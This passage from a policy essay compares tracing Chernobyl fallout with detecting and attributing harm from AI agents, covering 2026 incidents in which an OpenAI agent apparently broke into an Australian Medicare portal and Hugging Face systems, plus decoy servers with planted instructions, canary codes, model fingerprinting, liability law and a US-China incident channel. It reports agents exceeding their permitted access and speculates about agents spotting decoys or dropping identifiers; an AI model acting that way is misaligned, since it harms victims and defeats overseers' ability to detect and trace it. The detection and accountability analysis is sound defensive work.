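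A duty on developers to search their records would fill the gap, but it could be expensive. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry's members and the public that it would review tests dating back to November 2025. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) with the help of its own models. Smaller developers could not afford that, although they would also have fewer records to search.

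### Detection without the developer's word

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff immediately. It has also cut off live internet access in these research environments and now gives models stored copies of web pages. Both measures should make a repeat less likely, but the harmed country still has to trust the developer's claim that they work. For AI harm to be visible in the way fallout was, someone other than the developer has to hold the evidence.

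The first place to look is the victim's own computers. Servers can record every request they receive, and a system can flag unusual ones, much as a radiation monitor flags a reading above the natural background. Many organisations do this badly. In *M-Trends 2025*, the security company Mandiant found that 57 per cent of the victims it investigated had first learned of an intrusion from someone outside. Services Australia was in the same position, and even after its staff knew where to search, they needed OpenAI's help to understand what the agent had done. Records kept on a separate machine, beyond an intruder's reach, would have let them check OpenAI's account.

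Ordinary records show an intrusion but not whether AI carried it out, which decoys can help determine. Reworr and Volkov, of the research group Palisade, set up fake servers that looked vulnerable and planted instructions in them that a language model would be likely to follow and an ordinary hacking program would ignore. They also timed the replies, because a model answers faster than a person. In a few months they recorded more than eight million attempted attacks, only eight of which appeared to come from AI agents. That was in 2024 and early 2025, so agents are probably much more common now. A shared network of decoys, with the results open to every participating government, would be the closest equivalent to the air filters of the 1950s.

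An agent that can tell a test from real use might recognise a decoy server and leave it alone. Radiation monitors do not have this problem, because caesium decays in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Decoys also detect only the agents that come across them. The agent in the Medicare case was looking for particular statistics and would have had no reason to visit a fake server that did not offer them.

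Websites could also require agents to identify themselves with a digital signature that the developer issues. Honest developers could then show which traffic was theirs, and websites would have reason to look more closely at unsigned automated traffic. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task might not sign its requests, so identification would work best if the developer's network signed them automatically and the agent could not remove the signature.

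The developer's records are the most reliable, because they show what the agent was asked to do and everything it did afterwards. Independent evaluators inside the company could search them and tell a foreign victim directly, if their contracts allowed it. Governments could require developers to keep the records for a fixed period, so that a victim who noticed something months later could ask for them. These measures work for hosted models from countries that will cooperate. But developers of open-weight models have no record of what other people's copies do, and Australia could hardly expect to send an evaluator into a Chinese laboratory, or China into an American one. In those cases a country has only its own monitoring to rely on, and Australia's did not raise an alarm in June 2026.

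## Can the harm be traced, and does anyone answer for it?

A government that has detected harm on its territory must find out who caused it before it can complain. In 1986 Swedish scientists traced the fallout to the Soviet Union about six hours after the alarm at Forsmark. In July 2026 an American company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by an AI intruder and still could not identify the source until the source came forward. Although nobody doubted where the Chernobyl fallout had come from, the Soviet Union never paid its neighbours for the damage.

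### From an air filter to the Soviet Union

Sweden's radiation protection institute heard about the high readings at Forsmark at about 10 a.m. on 28 April. According to its report, *Chernobyl – its impact on Sweden* (1986), a research centre 200 km down the coast soon reported abnormal levels too, and Finland and Denmark confirmed the same. A leak at one Swedish plant could hardly explain abnormal readings in all these places.

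At 12.15 the news reached the National Defence Research Institute, which ran seven air-sampling stations to check compliance with nuclear test bans. Its staff had just collected a filter in Stockholm, and they analysed it at once. By about 1 p.m. they had concluded that a reactor accident had happened somewhere and that the air had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine.

The first conclusion, that the fallout came from a reactor rather than a bomb, rested on the mixture of substances on the filter. Both produce many of the same substances, but in different proportions, and caesium-134 is a particularly useful marker. It forms when stable caesium-133 absorbs a neutron. Most caesium-133 appears days after the uranium splits, as other products decay into it. A bomb's neutrons are gone in a tiny fraction of a second, so its fallout contains almost no caesium-134, whereas reactor fuel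 absorbs neutrons for months or years. A filter that ran near Stockholm from 28 to 30 April held 0.49 becquerels of caesium-134 for each becquerel of caesium-137. Because caesium-134 decays much faster, with a half-life of about two years, that is only one atom for every 30 of caesium-137, but a bomb could not have produced even that proportion.

The same ratio indicates how long the fuel had been in use. The amounts of caesium-137 and caesium-133 both grow in proportion to the number of atoms that have split. Caesium-134, which forms when caesium-133 absorbs neutrons, grows roughly as the square of that number, because there is more caesium-133 and it has had longer to absorb them. The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 therefore roughly doubles when fuel has burned for twice as long. In a reactor like Chernobyl's, a value near 0.5 fits fuel that has given off about 11 megawatt-days of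 heat per kilogram of uranium. That takes about 650 days at full power, and the reactor had started up in December 1983. After Fukushima, scientists combined this ratio with wind models to work out which of the plant's reactors had contaminated which areas.

Other substances on the filter helped scientists reconstruct the accident. Neptunium-239 has a half-life of less than two and a half days, so its presence meant the reactor had been running until recently. The filter held nearly eight times as much caesium-137 as zirconium-95, although a working core contains far more zirconium-95. Because caesium evaporates easily and zirconium does not, this ratio suggests that heat had driven the caesium out of the fuel.

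Devell, Tovedal and Bergström (1986) identified sixteen radioactive substances, most of them volatile, in air, grass and milk at the Studsvik research station. They also used an electron microscope to examine particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and estimated from the particles' form and composition that at least part of the core had reached about 2,500°C. Their paper, *Initial observations of fallout from the reactor accident at Chernobyl*, appeared in *Nature* in May, three months before Soviet experts described the accident in Vienna.

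To identify the country, the Swedes also needed wind data. A meteorologist can trace air backward from the place and time of a measurement by looking up the wind at the relevant height, moving the air back a short step and repeating. Sweden's weather service already sent such backward paths to the defence institute automatically every morning. The paths ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five candidates: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh. The result was imprecise, since Ignalina and Novovoronezh are almost 1,000 km apart, but all five plants were Soviet, so the diplomats knew which government to ask.

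Christer Persson, a meteorologist at the weather service, reached the same answer separately with a research model. He told the Kyiv Post that he could not get through to the radiation institute by telephone and eventually faxed his result without telling his superiors. When Moscow denied any accident, he began to fear that he had made a mistake and caused a political crisis. The Swedes also took other explanations seriously, and air force planes sampled the air up to 12 km, partly to rule out a nuclear-powered satellite that had fallen back to Earth.

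Later that year, Persson, Rodhe and De Geer reconstructed the route in more detail in *The Chernobyl accident* (1986), also published in *Ambio*. The cloud from the explosion had moved north-west and then north over the Baltic, and rain over eastern Sweden on 28 April had brought down most of the caesium. The cloud had travelled at a height of about 1,500 metres, according to Johanson's *The consequenses in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident*.

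### An attacker without a name

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions. The company had already reported the break-in to the police, as Booth (2026) confirms in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

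The attack ran from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI apparently did not yet know that its models were responsible. It said in a talk, summarised by Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that it had contacted Hugging Face on the 16th to ask whether Hugging Face was affected. Reuters reported in Calcalist that OpenAI staff found clues in internal logs over the following weekend. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

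Accounts of the sequence differ. In Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the companies first spoke on 20 July and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. Two of them said the announcement of 16 July made OpenAI realise its agent was the source. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first security alert to 19 July and the link with Hugging Face to 20 July. In every version, Hugging Face learned from OpenAI that OpenAI's agent was responsible.

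After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that his team had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. He had not said so publicly before. If the suspicion was as firm as he suggests, it pointed to the kind of source, as the isotopes did for the Swedes. But Hugging Face had nothing like the wind records to show which laboratory it was.

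Police might eventually have identified the attacker. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both based in the United States, so American investigators could have demanded OpenAI's records. If the evidence had pointed to a Chinese developer, they would have had to ask Beijing. Meanwhile, a victim has to make decisions that depend on who attacked it. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a company may have to notify clients, insurers and regulators before it knows whether the attacker was a criminal group, a state or a laboratory running a test.

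### What could identify an AI system

Investigators could use four kinds of evidence to connect an agent's actions to a source.

| Evidence | What it can identify | What it requires | If someone runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | The session that produced the actions | A developer that keeps logs and searches them honestly | The developer has no logs |
| Account records | The customer | Reliable checks on who customers are | A cloud company may know who rented the computers |
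| Model fingerprint | The family a model belongs to | Access to the suspect model, or at least to its answers | It leads to the original developer, not the user |
| Agent identifier | The agent's operator | Agents that carry one and websites that check it | The user can remove it |

Developers' logs and account records hold only part of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hugging Face case as its example. The victim can see what an agent does but not which account is behind it. The company hosting the model can identify the account but can't see what the agent does elsewhere.

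They propose that an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, put a distinctive code, for example RMA-7T4Q19, into a page or message the agent will read. The agent passes the text to its model, so the code ends up in the host's logs. The authority then asks companies to search their logs for the code within a narrow period. Six random letters and digits have more than two billion combinations, so a chance match is very unlikely. If a hostile operator filters out strange codes, the authority can hide the signal in features the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of a page's subject, layout and style. Removing those makes the agent less effective.

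Simple codes worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade them. But the authority has to reach the agent while it is still active, so the method would not have helped Australia, which learned of the Medicare breach months later. Chocron and colleagues also assume that the hosting company answers honestly. That assumption is reasonable when police deal with a domestic company, but much less reasonable between rival states, since a government could order its companies to say they found nothing.

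Fingerprints depend less on the developer's cooperation. A developer has to add a watermark before releasing the model, whereas a fingerprint uses features the model already has, as *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) explains. A good fingerprint has to survive changes to the model without matching unrelated models. Some methods compare the models' internal numbers, which extended further training can alter substantially, while others compare the models' answers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, search for prompts that make a model and those derived from it prefer the same words. *Stemma* (2026) sorts answers into a limited set of decisions, so that changes in wording matter less, and it separated related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier methods.

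*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to identify a model by how it internally represents refusing a request. The method identified 76 modified models with high accuracy, but it was weakened by attacks that remove a model's safeguards, and someone preparing a cyberattack would have good reason to remove them. Most fingerprinting research is meant to catch people who copy a company's model, and in those cases the investigator can usually question the suspect model freely. The victim of a cyberattack often has only a record of what the AI agent did.

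Harm from AI agents would be easier to trace if agents carried identifiers. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes proposals for verifiable digital identities, separate identifiers for each running copy of a system, and logs that others can audit, but considers them too new to judge. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that when agents set off one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers, and identifying each agent would not fully settle who is responsible.

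Open-weight models weaken all of this, because a person with a copy and suitable hardware needs no account, leaves no record with the developer and can delete an identifier. A fingerprint might show that the model descended from Alibaba's Qwen, but not which of the many developers who have built on that series was responsible. Whoever supplied the computers may hold the best remaining evidence. Luo (2026) notes that cloud companies can identify customers, preserve records and restrict access. Attackers who own their machines or have hijacked someone else's avoid this check too.

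*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three findings about a cyber operation: which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Even good evidence for one may not prove the others. At Chernobyl, all three led to the Soviet state. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the model was American, but the people using it allegedly worked for China. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI built and ran the models, but nobody ordered the attack.

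### What states owe one another

International law has long required states to prevent serious damage to other countries from activities on their territory. The best-known precedent involved a private company, whose smelter at Trail in British Columbia sent sulphur fumes into Washington State between the wars, damaging crops and trees. Canada agreed to arbitration and to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932, and the tribunal awarded a further $78,000 in 1938. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country. It required clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

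In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

Lawyers usually describe the duty to prevent such harm as one of due diligence. A state has to take the precautions a careful government would, given its resources and what it knows about the danger. It does not have to guarantee safety, so an accident alone does not prove a breach. Some lawyers think states should pay for damage from unusually dangerous activities even when they were careful, but governments have never generally accepted such a rule.

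It is also unclear how far the duty extends beyond fields such as pollution. The claim that it covers every kind of activity is recent, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* (2024), which traces the claim to academic initiatives on cyberspace that have influenced governments' positions. A state that rejected the claim could argue that the duty does not apply to AI.

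### Why the Soviet Union never paid

No state obtained compensation for Chernobyl, and none is known to have presented a formal claim, although Britain and Sweden reserved the right to. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the two main nuclear liability treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Even those treaties make a plant's operator liable rather than the state, and they allow limits on the amount.

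Before Chernobyl, the Soviet Union had paid for radioactive damage abroad in a case covered by a treaty. In January 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground whether or not it was careless. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million without admitting liability.

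Without a treaty, a government claiming compensation for Chernobyl would have had to show that the Soviet Union had been careless. That might have been possible after August 1986, when Soviet experts themselves described serious errors. Proving damage would have been harder, because most of the losses abroad came from precautions the harmed countries had chosen themselves. Swedish farmers kept their cows indoors and could not sell contaminated reindeer meat. Foreign tourism to Sweden also fell, partly because of exaggerated press reports. A tribunal would have had to decide which precautions were reasonable when even authorities within West Germany disagreed about milk.

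There was probably no tribunal to decide it either. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and the Soviet Union had not accepted its jurisdiction in advance.

Governments with reactors had a further reason not to seek compensation. If West Germany had won a large award, the precedent might one day have required it to pay Denmark or France. Because an accident in one of these countries could harm the others, they had an interest in safer reactors, but they were also wary of liability. Austria had no reactors and wanted rules on compensation, but it had no better access to a court than anyone else.

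The harmed countries therefore bore their own costs. The Swedish government promised early on to compensate people in Sweden. From 1993 Western governments paid for repairs to Soviet-designed reactors, so money moved from the harmed countries towards the source of the harm. Governments agreed on better rules for later accidents, including a 1988 protocol linking the Paris and Vienna conventions, but the protocol did nothing for those who had already lost money.

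### Applying the same law to a company's model

Suppose an American company's model seriously damages a hospital system in another country, and everyone accepts the company's account of what happened. The harmed government would first have to connect the damage to the US government. A state is responsible for its own agencies, as the Soviet Union was for Chernobyl, but generally not for a private company unless the state directed or controlled the company's actions. Otherwise, the harmed government would have to argue that the US government failed to supervise the developer properly.

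Much then depends on what Washington knew. Before July 2026, it could have argued that nobody expected a test to end in an attack on another company. That argument would be much weaker after OpenAI's announcement, so the Hugging Face incident may matter legally even though it did little damage. The harmed government would also have to say which precautions were missing. AI developers have no agreed international standard of care, and a country with few rules could reply that other countries' rules are no stricter.

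The kind of damage could be another obstacle. The UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on preventing transboundary harm in 2001, but they cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences". Fumes and fallout clearly qualify, but stolen files might not. A power cut that killed patients would be harder to exclude.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) seeks a firmer basis in the right to life. Human rights courts have required governments to protect people from natural disasters and environmental damage, and the Inter-American Court has held that a state can be responsible for significant damage abroad from activities on its territory. The paper concludes that a state must therefore act against threats to life abroad from AI developed at home. This duty would cover a deadly accident but not most cyberattacks. The United States also does not accept the Inter-American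 Court's jurisdiction.

Luo asks, more practically, how governments could carry out a duty of due diligence, where one applies, by regulating the companies that supply computing power. Luo does not claim that international law binds those companies directly. The proposal would also help with tracing harm, because a government that required cloud companies to keep customer records would be both taking a precaution and preserving evidence.

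Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, focuses more on compensating victims than on proving a state at fault. Her example is a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company is the obvious party to sue, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Tran considers approaches from nuclear law and other fields, such as liability without proof of fault, directing all claims to a single party, and shared compensation funds. She proposes no particular scheme because she thinks rivalry over AI makes agreement on binding rules unlikely. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, had warned that a harmful AI system might be impossible to link to any jurisdiction, in which case a fund might be the only source of payment.

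Domestic law could reach the developer more directly, but even that is uncertain. The law firm Clyde & Co wrote in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), in the week of OpenAI's announcement, that it was too early to say whether OpenAI had broken any law, including the main American statute on computer crime.

### Did tracing or forgiveness produce the candour?

Tracing the fallout to the Soviet Union may have hastened Moscow's admission of the accident in 1986 without causing it. Moscow admitted the accident on the evening of 28 April, after Swedish diplomats had asked about it more than once, but the Soviet leadership was already discussing an announcement that day. Sweden's measurements also limited what Moscow could plausibly claim later. By August, foreign laboratories had their own evidence of what had escaped and how hot the core had been. But air filters could not reveal that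 the control rods were defective, which was among the facts Soviet experts played down in Vienna.

The opposite view is that the experts could speak freely because nobody was about to demand compensation. They faced no vote of censure at the August meeting, and neither convention dealt with compensation. If a claim had been pending, every mistake they admitted would have been evidence for the claimant. This is plausible, but it may give too much credit to governments' restraint. Governments had strong legal and selfish reasons not to claim, and the conventions were ready before anyone could have prepared a serious case.

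The two views are easier to reconcile if one asks when a source saves money by hiding an accident. Suppose a source that admits an accident must pay compensation *L*. If it stays silent, others trace the accident to it with probability *q*, and it must then pay *L* plus a penalty *s* for the cover-up. Admission is cheaper on average if *L* is less than *q*(*L* + *s*), which means *q* must exceed *L*/(*L* + *s*). With a penalty of 20 and compensation of 100, the chance of discovery must exceed 83 per cent before admission is cheaper. If compensation is 10, it need only exceed 33 per cent.

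For a large release of fallout, *q* is close to 1, so the threat of a claim would have given Moscow little extra reason to deny the accident. But it could have made Soviet experts more guarded about the causes, which foreigners could not measure. Many AI incidents have a much lower *q*. If only the developer's logs show what happened, a developer facing heavy liability might say nothing, or might not search the logs at all.

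However, liability also gives a country a reason to be careful. In the example of countries A and B, precautions cost A 10 and save it 7.5, so A does not take them. If A also had to pay for B's damage, precautions would save it 15, and A would take them without any treaty. When investigators trace only a share *q* of accidents, the saving is 7.5 + 7.5*q*, which exceeds 10 only if *q* is more than one third. Better tracing therefore also strengthens the incentive for prevention. Forgiving the source makes sense mainly where tracing is poor, because the incentive it gives up might not have worked there anyway.

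The Hugging Face case fits this reasoning but does not test it well. OpenAI announced its role while its legal position was unclear, but by then Hugging Face knew the source and the FBI was reportedly involved, so OpenAI had very little to gain from silence. Hugging Face's Delangue thanked OpenAI and said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, but both firms had commercial reasons to get along.

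### A tracer experiment for AI

Without waiting for a disaster, researchers could measure how well investigators trace AI agents. Meteorologists ran a similar test after Chernobyl. In October 1994 they released a harmless gas in Brittany, measured it at 168 stations in 17 European countries and compared the measurements with their models' predictions. For AI, several developers could run agents against organisations that had agreed to be targets, and investigators would try to identify the source without the developers' help. Some of the agents should use open-weight models, and some should run on computers in a country that refuses to share records. The share of correct answers would estimate *q*. Wrong answers would matter too, because a government that accuses the wrong rival may be worse off than one that accuses nobody.

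A government could also test whether liability discourages disclosure by protecting AI developers who report incidents for a few years, much as the United States protects pilots. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The government could then check whether developers began to report a larger share of the incidents that victims had also found for themselves. That would be better evidence than a rise in total reports, which might only mean that incidents were becoming more common.

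## Do rivals respond with cooperation or with blame?

In May 1986, Western governments that wanted a treaty with the Soviet bloc on reporting nuclear accidents also stopped buying the bloc's fresh food. A country that can see a harm and trace it to another country has a reason to work with that country, but also someone to blame. In September 2026, the United States agreed with China to open a line for reporting AI incidents, and seven weeks later it tightened its limits on the chips China uses to build AI.

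### Threat or accident

Securitisation means treating a problem as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures, such as secrecy, bans or the use of force. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone with authority declares that the survival of something people value, usually the state, is in danger. If the audience accepts this, the government can do things it could not normally justify, whether or not the danger is real.

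A government that treats an event as an accident wants to know how the machine failed and whether its own could fail the same way, so the foreign engineers who saw the failure are useful to it. If it treats the event as a threat, it suspects those engineers, and anything it tells them about its own weaknesses might help an enemy.

Even a danger to all of humanity does not guarantee that rivals will cooperate. Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in a 2023 thesis that great powers often fail to act together against such dangers because each treats them as a matter of national security. One of his cases was the failure to put atomic energy under international control after 1945.

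The two reactions have opposite effects in the example of countries A and B. Suppose each country's hostility is 0.2, meaning that it counts every unit the other gains as a loss of 0.2 units to itself. An agreement on precautions then holds if δ, the value today of a benefit of 1 due next year, is at least 0.50. Now suppose an accident convinces both countries that the next one would do damage of 60 in each, instead of 50. If their hostility stays at 0.2, the minimum δ falls to 0.30 and the agreement becomes easier to keep. But if the accident also raises their hostility to 0.5, the minimum rises to 0.58 and the agreement becomes harder to keep than it was before the accident.

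### The food ban

On 12 May 1986 the European Community suspended imports of many fresh foods from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia. The ban covered countries at least partly within 1,000 km of the reactor. This left out East Germany, whose nearest point is a little over 1,000 km away. East Germany had special access to the West German market, which may have influenced the choice of radius. The ban also left out Austria and Sweden, although later maps show that each had more contaminated land than any of the banned countries except the Soviet Union.

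Poland and Hungary, which relied on food exports to earn Western currency, protested that the ban was discriminatory. When Washington offered Poland powdered milk for its children, the Polish government's spokesman, Jerzy Urban, offered blankets and sleeping bags for the homeless of New York. Within the Community, Italy held up the ban until the other members promised not to set stricter limits for its produce than for their own.

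The ban, which looks like blame along Cold War lines, lasted less than three weeks. At the end of May the Community replaced it with its limits on caesium, which applied to food from every country outside the Community, so Polish and Austrian cherries had to pass the same test. Because caesium is easy to measure, importers could judge food by its contamination instead of its origin. Without a test, a ban by country might have been the only precaution available, and it would probably have lasted much longer.

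### Accusations and offers of help

Early Western press reports were often wild. The New York Post reported 15,000 bodies in a mass grave. In a radio address on 4 May, President Reagan said the Soviets "owe the world an explanation". The Soviet press accused Washington of using the accident to distract people from its own nuclear tests. In his television address of 14 May, Gorbachev complained of a "mountain of lies" and said Western governments wanted to discredit the Soviet Union.

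Practical cooperation began in the same fortnight. Moscow declined the American government's offer of help but accepted one from Robert Gale, a bone marrow specialist from Los Angeles, who treated the patients with the worst radiation injuries alongside Soviet doctors. Blix flew over the reactor on 8 May. The Soviet government then agreed to send the IAEA daily readings from seven monitoring stations, most of them near its western border. This was more than four months before any treaty required such reports.

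Accusations were strongest when outsiders knew little about the accident, and Soviet silence in the first days did much to make rumours of mass graves believable. After Soviet experts explained the accident in August, Western delegates praised their frankness, and hardly anyone still talked about mass graves. This fits the idea that information reduces blame, although the general improvement in East–West relations would also have softened Western language by the autumn.

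### What the polls measured

Connie de Boer and Ineke Catsburg compared polls for *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1988 and found that opposition to nuclear power rose after Chernobyl. Christopher Flavin of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group in Washington, collected figures from several countries in *Reassessing Nuclear Power* (1987). Most of the polls asked whether people opposed building more nuclear plants, though the wording differed between countries.

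| Country | Opposed before Chernobyl | Opposed after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 46% | 83% | +37 |
| Yugoslavia | 40% | 74% | +34 |
| Finland | 33% | 64% | +31 |
| United Kingdom | 65% | 83% | +18 |
| United States | 67% | 78% | +11 |
| Canada | 60% | 70% | +10 |

Opposition to nuclear power rose about three times as much in the three worst-affected countries as in North America, where almost no fallout landed. That supports the shared-danger account, though opposition also had more room to grow where it had been low. Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist of risk, found in 1990 that opinion had partly recovered in several countries.

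These questions were about people's own power stations, so they show that a Soviet accident turned many Europeans against reactors at home. Soviet officials had some reason to welcome this, because people who blame the technology are less likely to blame the foreign government that used it badly. Western governments with nuclear industries had the opposite incentive, and many defended their own reactors by stressing how badly the Soviet ones were designed. But they could not then claim that reactors abroad were nothing to fear, which helps to explain why they wanted those reactors improved and did not settle for better publicity.

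### Australia and an ally's company

Australia treated the breach of its Medicare statistics portal as a company's failure. It complained to OpenAI, which apologised, rather than to the US government. Governments handle industrial accidents in a similar way.

Australia has treated Chinese AI differently. In February 2025 it banned the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from government computers and phones, citing an unacceptable security risk, although DeepSeek's models were not known to have broken into anything. The two cases are not strictly comparable, since the worry about DeepSeek was that Chinese law could give Beijing access to users' data, while OpenAI's agent started outside the government's systems. Even so, if a Chinese company's agent had retrieved files from a government portal, an apology probably would not have ended the matter.

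The Medicare case is weak evidence of how rivals behave, because Australia and the United States are military allies who share intelligence. A government risks little by calling an ally's mistake an accident, but if a rival is responsible, it must also consider that the "accident" might have been an attack.

### The companies at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The speakers included the heads of both the company whose agents had carried out the July attack and the company they had attacked.

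The Security Council deals with threats to international peace and can impose sanctions or authorise force, so a government that wanted to frame AI as a security threat might well start there. But a briefing commits nobody to anything. The Council had also discussed AI in July 2023, when a co-founder of Anthropic was among the speakers, so its discussions of AI did not begin with the incidents of 2026.

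The two leading AI powers also disagreed about the UN's role. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration criticised developers that week for "doomerism" and for proposing "globalist governance". Five days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has an interest in a larger forum, because most UN members use AI built elsewhere and many resent American control of chips.

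### The agreement of 25 September

Relations over AI were poor in the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an American accusation that China was making "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China's reply that the United States wanted a monopoly. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay on slowing down by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but also unnecessary, because the presidents could give their officials political room to talk just by acknowledging that AI endangered both countries.

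Trump sounded reluctant. On the day the talks began, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presents the meeting as a contrast between Xi's call for safeguards and Trump's resistance to curbs.

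They nevertheless announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which closely match except in terminology. Washington called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text did not use it. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November 2026".

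A difference over names could matter once the two sides have to decide what to report, though it matters little while they mean the same thing. If "super intelligence" came to mean only the most advanced systems, an American official might see no need to report an accident with an ordinary model, even though a Chinese official would expect to hear about it.

Neither government published rules for the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, considered that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement and noted that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met. The presidents therefore approved something their officials had already prepared, much as ministers in September 1986 adopted texts that experts had finished in August. Unlike these officials, the experts of 1986 had settled what a report must contain.

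### What happened in November

Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said on or shortly before 11 November that the United States and China had launched the dialogue. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said they were setting up a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. He also wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither subject. Bessent acknowledged that the two countries' interests might diverge.

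The governments had not announced a separate date for the next exchange by 17 November. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it.

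The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), also differs. In it, Xi calls for closer communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, but the article does not mention guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of separate AI talks or said that the channel was working. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. If they do count it, its only known result on AI is a phrase that Trump left undefined and Xi's officials did not repeat.

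The rivalry continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the United States further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive had also just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that farm trade might build some trust.

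### The channel beside the 1986 convention

The table compares the channel, as the two governments had described it by early December, with the Early Notification Convention.

| | Early Notification Convention | US–China AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty | Parallel public statements |
| Parties | 133, and open to any state | The United States and China |
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and matter for another state's radiological safety | A "serious incident", which nobody has defined |
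| Required content | Facility, time, cause, size of release, weather, monitoring results and protective measures | None published |
| Recipient | The IAEA and every state that the release may affect | The other government |
| Contact point | Reachable at all hours | Nobody has said who will staff it |
| Follow-up | Updates, answers to questions, and a procedure for disputes | None published |

The convention is vague about when a country must give notice, which a government that wants to stay silent can exploit. But it covers physical releases that other countries can often measure. For AI, the missing definition matters more, because the country that receives a report may have no other evidence. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, a government could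 mistake a technical failure for an attack.

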